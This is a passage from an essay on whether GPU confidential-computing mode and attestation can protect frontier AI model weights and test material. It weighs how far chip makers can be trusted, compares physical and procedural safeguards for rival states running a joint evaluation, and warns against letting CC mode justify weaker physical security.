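| The root key behind every GPU's certificate | Certify a key that belongs to no real GPU, so that an imitation passes attestation |
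| The closed firmware | Leave in a flaw or hidden function that outsiders cannot look for in the source code |
| The signing of updates and revocations | Approve a harmful update, or revoke certificates so that genuine GPUs fail attestation |

The signature check that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe blocks an attacker's firmware, but it also prevents a foreign government from installing a version that it has written or reviewed itself.

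Revocation is a concern even for a government that trusts NVIDIA to keep secrets. If a ministry releases its decryption keys only to GPUs that pass attestation, a revoked certificate would stop its service. Stored revocation data would let the ministry keep working only until the data became too old to rely on.

Requiring a second root of trust, as Apple does, protects less against the American government than against a stolen key, because NVIDIA, Intel, AMD and Google are all American companies. There is no public evidence that the government has forced any of them to issue a false certificate, but a rival state would struggle to rule this out.

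### What a doubtful government could accept instead

A government or regulator that does not trust the chip makers or the operator can ask for other safeguards, but most of these are better at protecting the integrity of results than at keeping data secret.

| Safeguard | What it does for results | What it does for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection | Can reveal swapped parts or devices on the memory bus | Little once the inspectors have left |
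| Jointly guarded site | Prevents either side from tampering alone | Prevents either side from opening a machine alone |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Shows which results to discard | Reveals a theft only afterwards |
| Enclosure that erases its keys when opened | Shows which results to discard | Can stop the theft, if it reacts in time |
| Second attestation source | Forces a forger to defeat both | Helps if the key broker requires both, but a second copy on another machine adds a target |
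| Open design for the security processor | Lets both sides look for flaws | The same, though the factory may not have followed the design |

Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can withstand every attack by a state. A state can open individual chips in a laboratory, but opening thousands would be implausibly expensive and would probably leave evidence. This standard is sensible for counting chips or checking test scores, but not for protecting frontier weights, because opening one machine is enough to steal them and the evidence of tampering would only reveal the theft afterwards.

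Protecting highly sensitive material requires an enclosure that erases its keys when it detects tampering. Ansari describes proposals for chips that wipe their secrets, and can permanently disable themselves, when sensors detect an intrusion. The proposals' designers expect that achieving high physical security will take several years.

Two rival states that wanted to test a model could combine several of these safeguards today:

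1. They buy more servers than they need on the open market. Each side picks some at random for the test and takes others apart in its own laboratory.
2. They install the chosen servers at a neutral site, seal them together and guard them in mixed pairs.
3. Each side encrypts its material for the attested program. The servers have no outside connection.
4. The program produces one short, agreed result, which both sides read before it leaves the building.
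5. The servers stay under joint guard, or both sides watch their destruction. Eight GPUs at about $30,000 each would cost $240,000, a small sum beside the value of a frontier model.

Random selection protects against tampering with particular machines, but not against a backdoor that the chip maker put into every GPU, since the samples would all match. The sealed room and short output limit what such a backdoor could send out, but the firmware could still falsify the result. To check for that, the two sides could repeat part of the test on a different maker's chips at the same site.

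This arrangement seems good enough for test questions, which the auditor can replace if they leak. I would not recommend it for model weights whose theft could shift the balance of power between the two states.

### One layer, or false confidence

The best argument for using CC mode is that the alternative is usually a machine without it. Developers already put weights on other companies' clouds. With CC mode, an administrator there who wants to copy the weights must find a flaw or get physical access, which rules out many potential thieves even if it does not stop a state. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls this an important step for companies aiming at SL5. The Confidential Computing Consortium goes further and describes the technology as a foundation for protecting frontier models, but its members sell it, so the RAND experts' support for it as a next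 step is better evidence.

Sceptics can reply that a layer of security adds nothing if people use it as a reason to remove another. A company might move its model weights from its own guarded building to several rented ones because the machines there pass attestation, leaving more copies under weaker physical security. Ansari warns that governance proposals that ignore determined attackers can create a false sense of security and delay stronger measures. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, which supports that concern.

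Protecting the weights can also distract from other things worth stealing. A later RAND report notes that a developer can lock weights in one place, whereas the ideas behind them are spread across code, documents and people's heads. A rival that learned how to train the model might not need the weights, and a TEE can't stop an engineer from taking that knowledge to a new employer.

These are good reasons not to rely on CC mode alone, but they don't justify leaving it off. An organisation can avoid most of the false confidence with a rule that turning CC mode on never justifies fewer guards, weaker vetting or more copies of the material. For material that a state would try hard to steal, the organisation should choose the site and staff as if CC mode were off, and then turn CC mode on.
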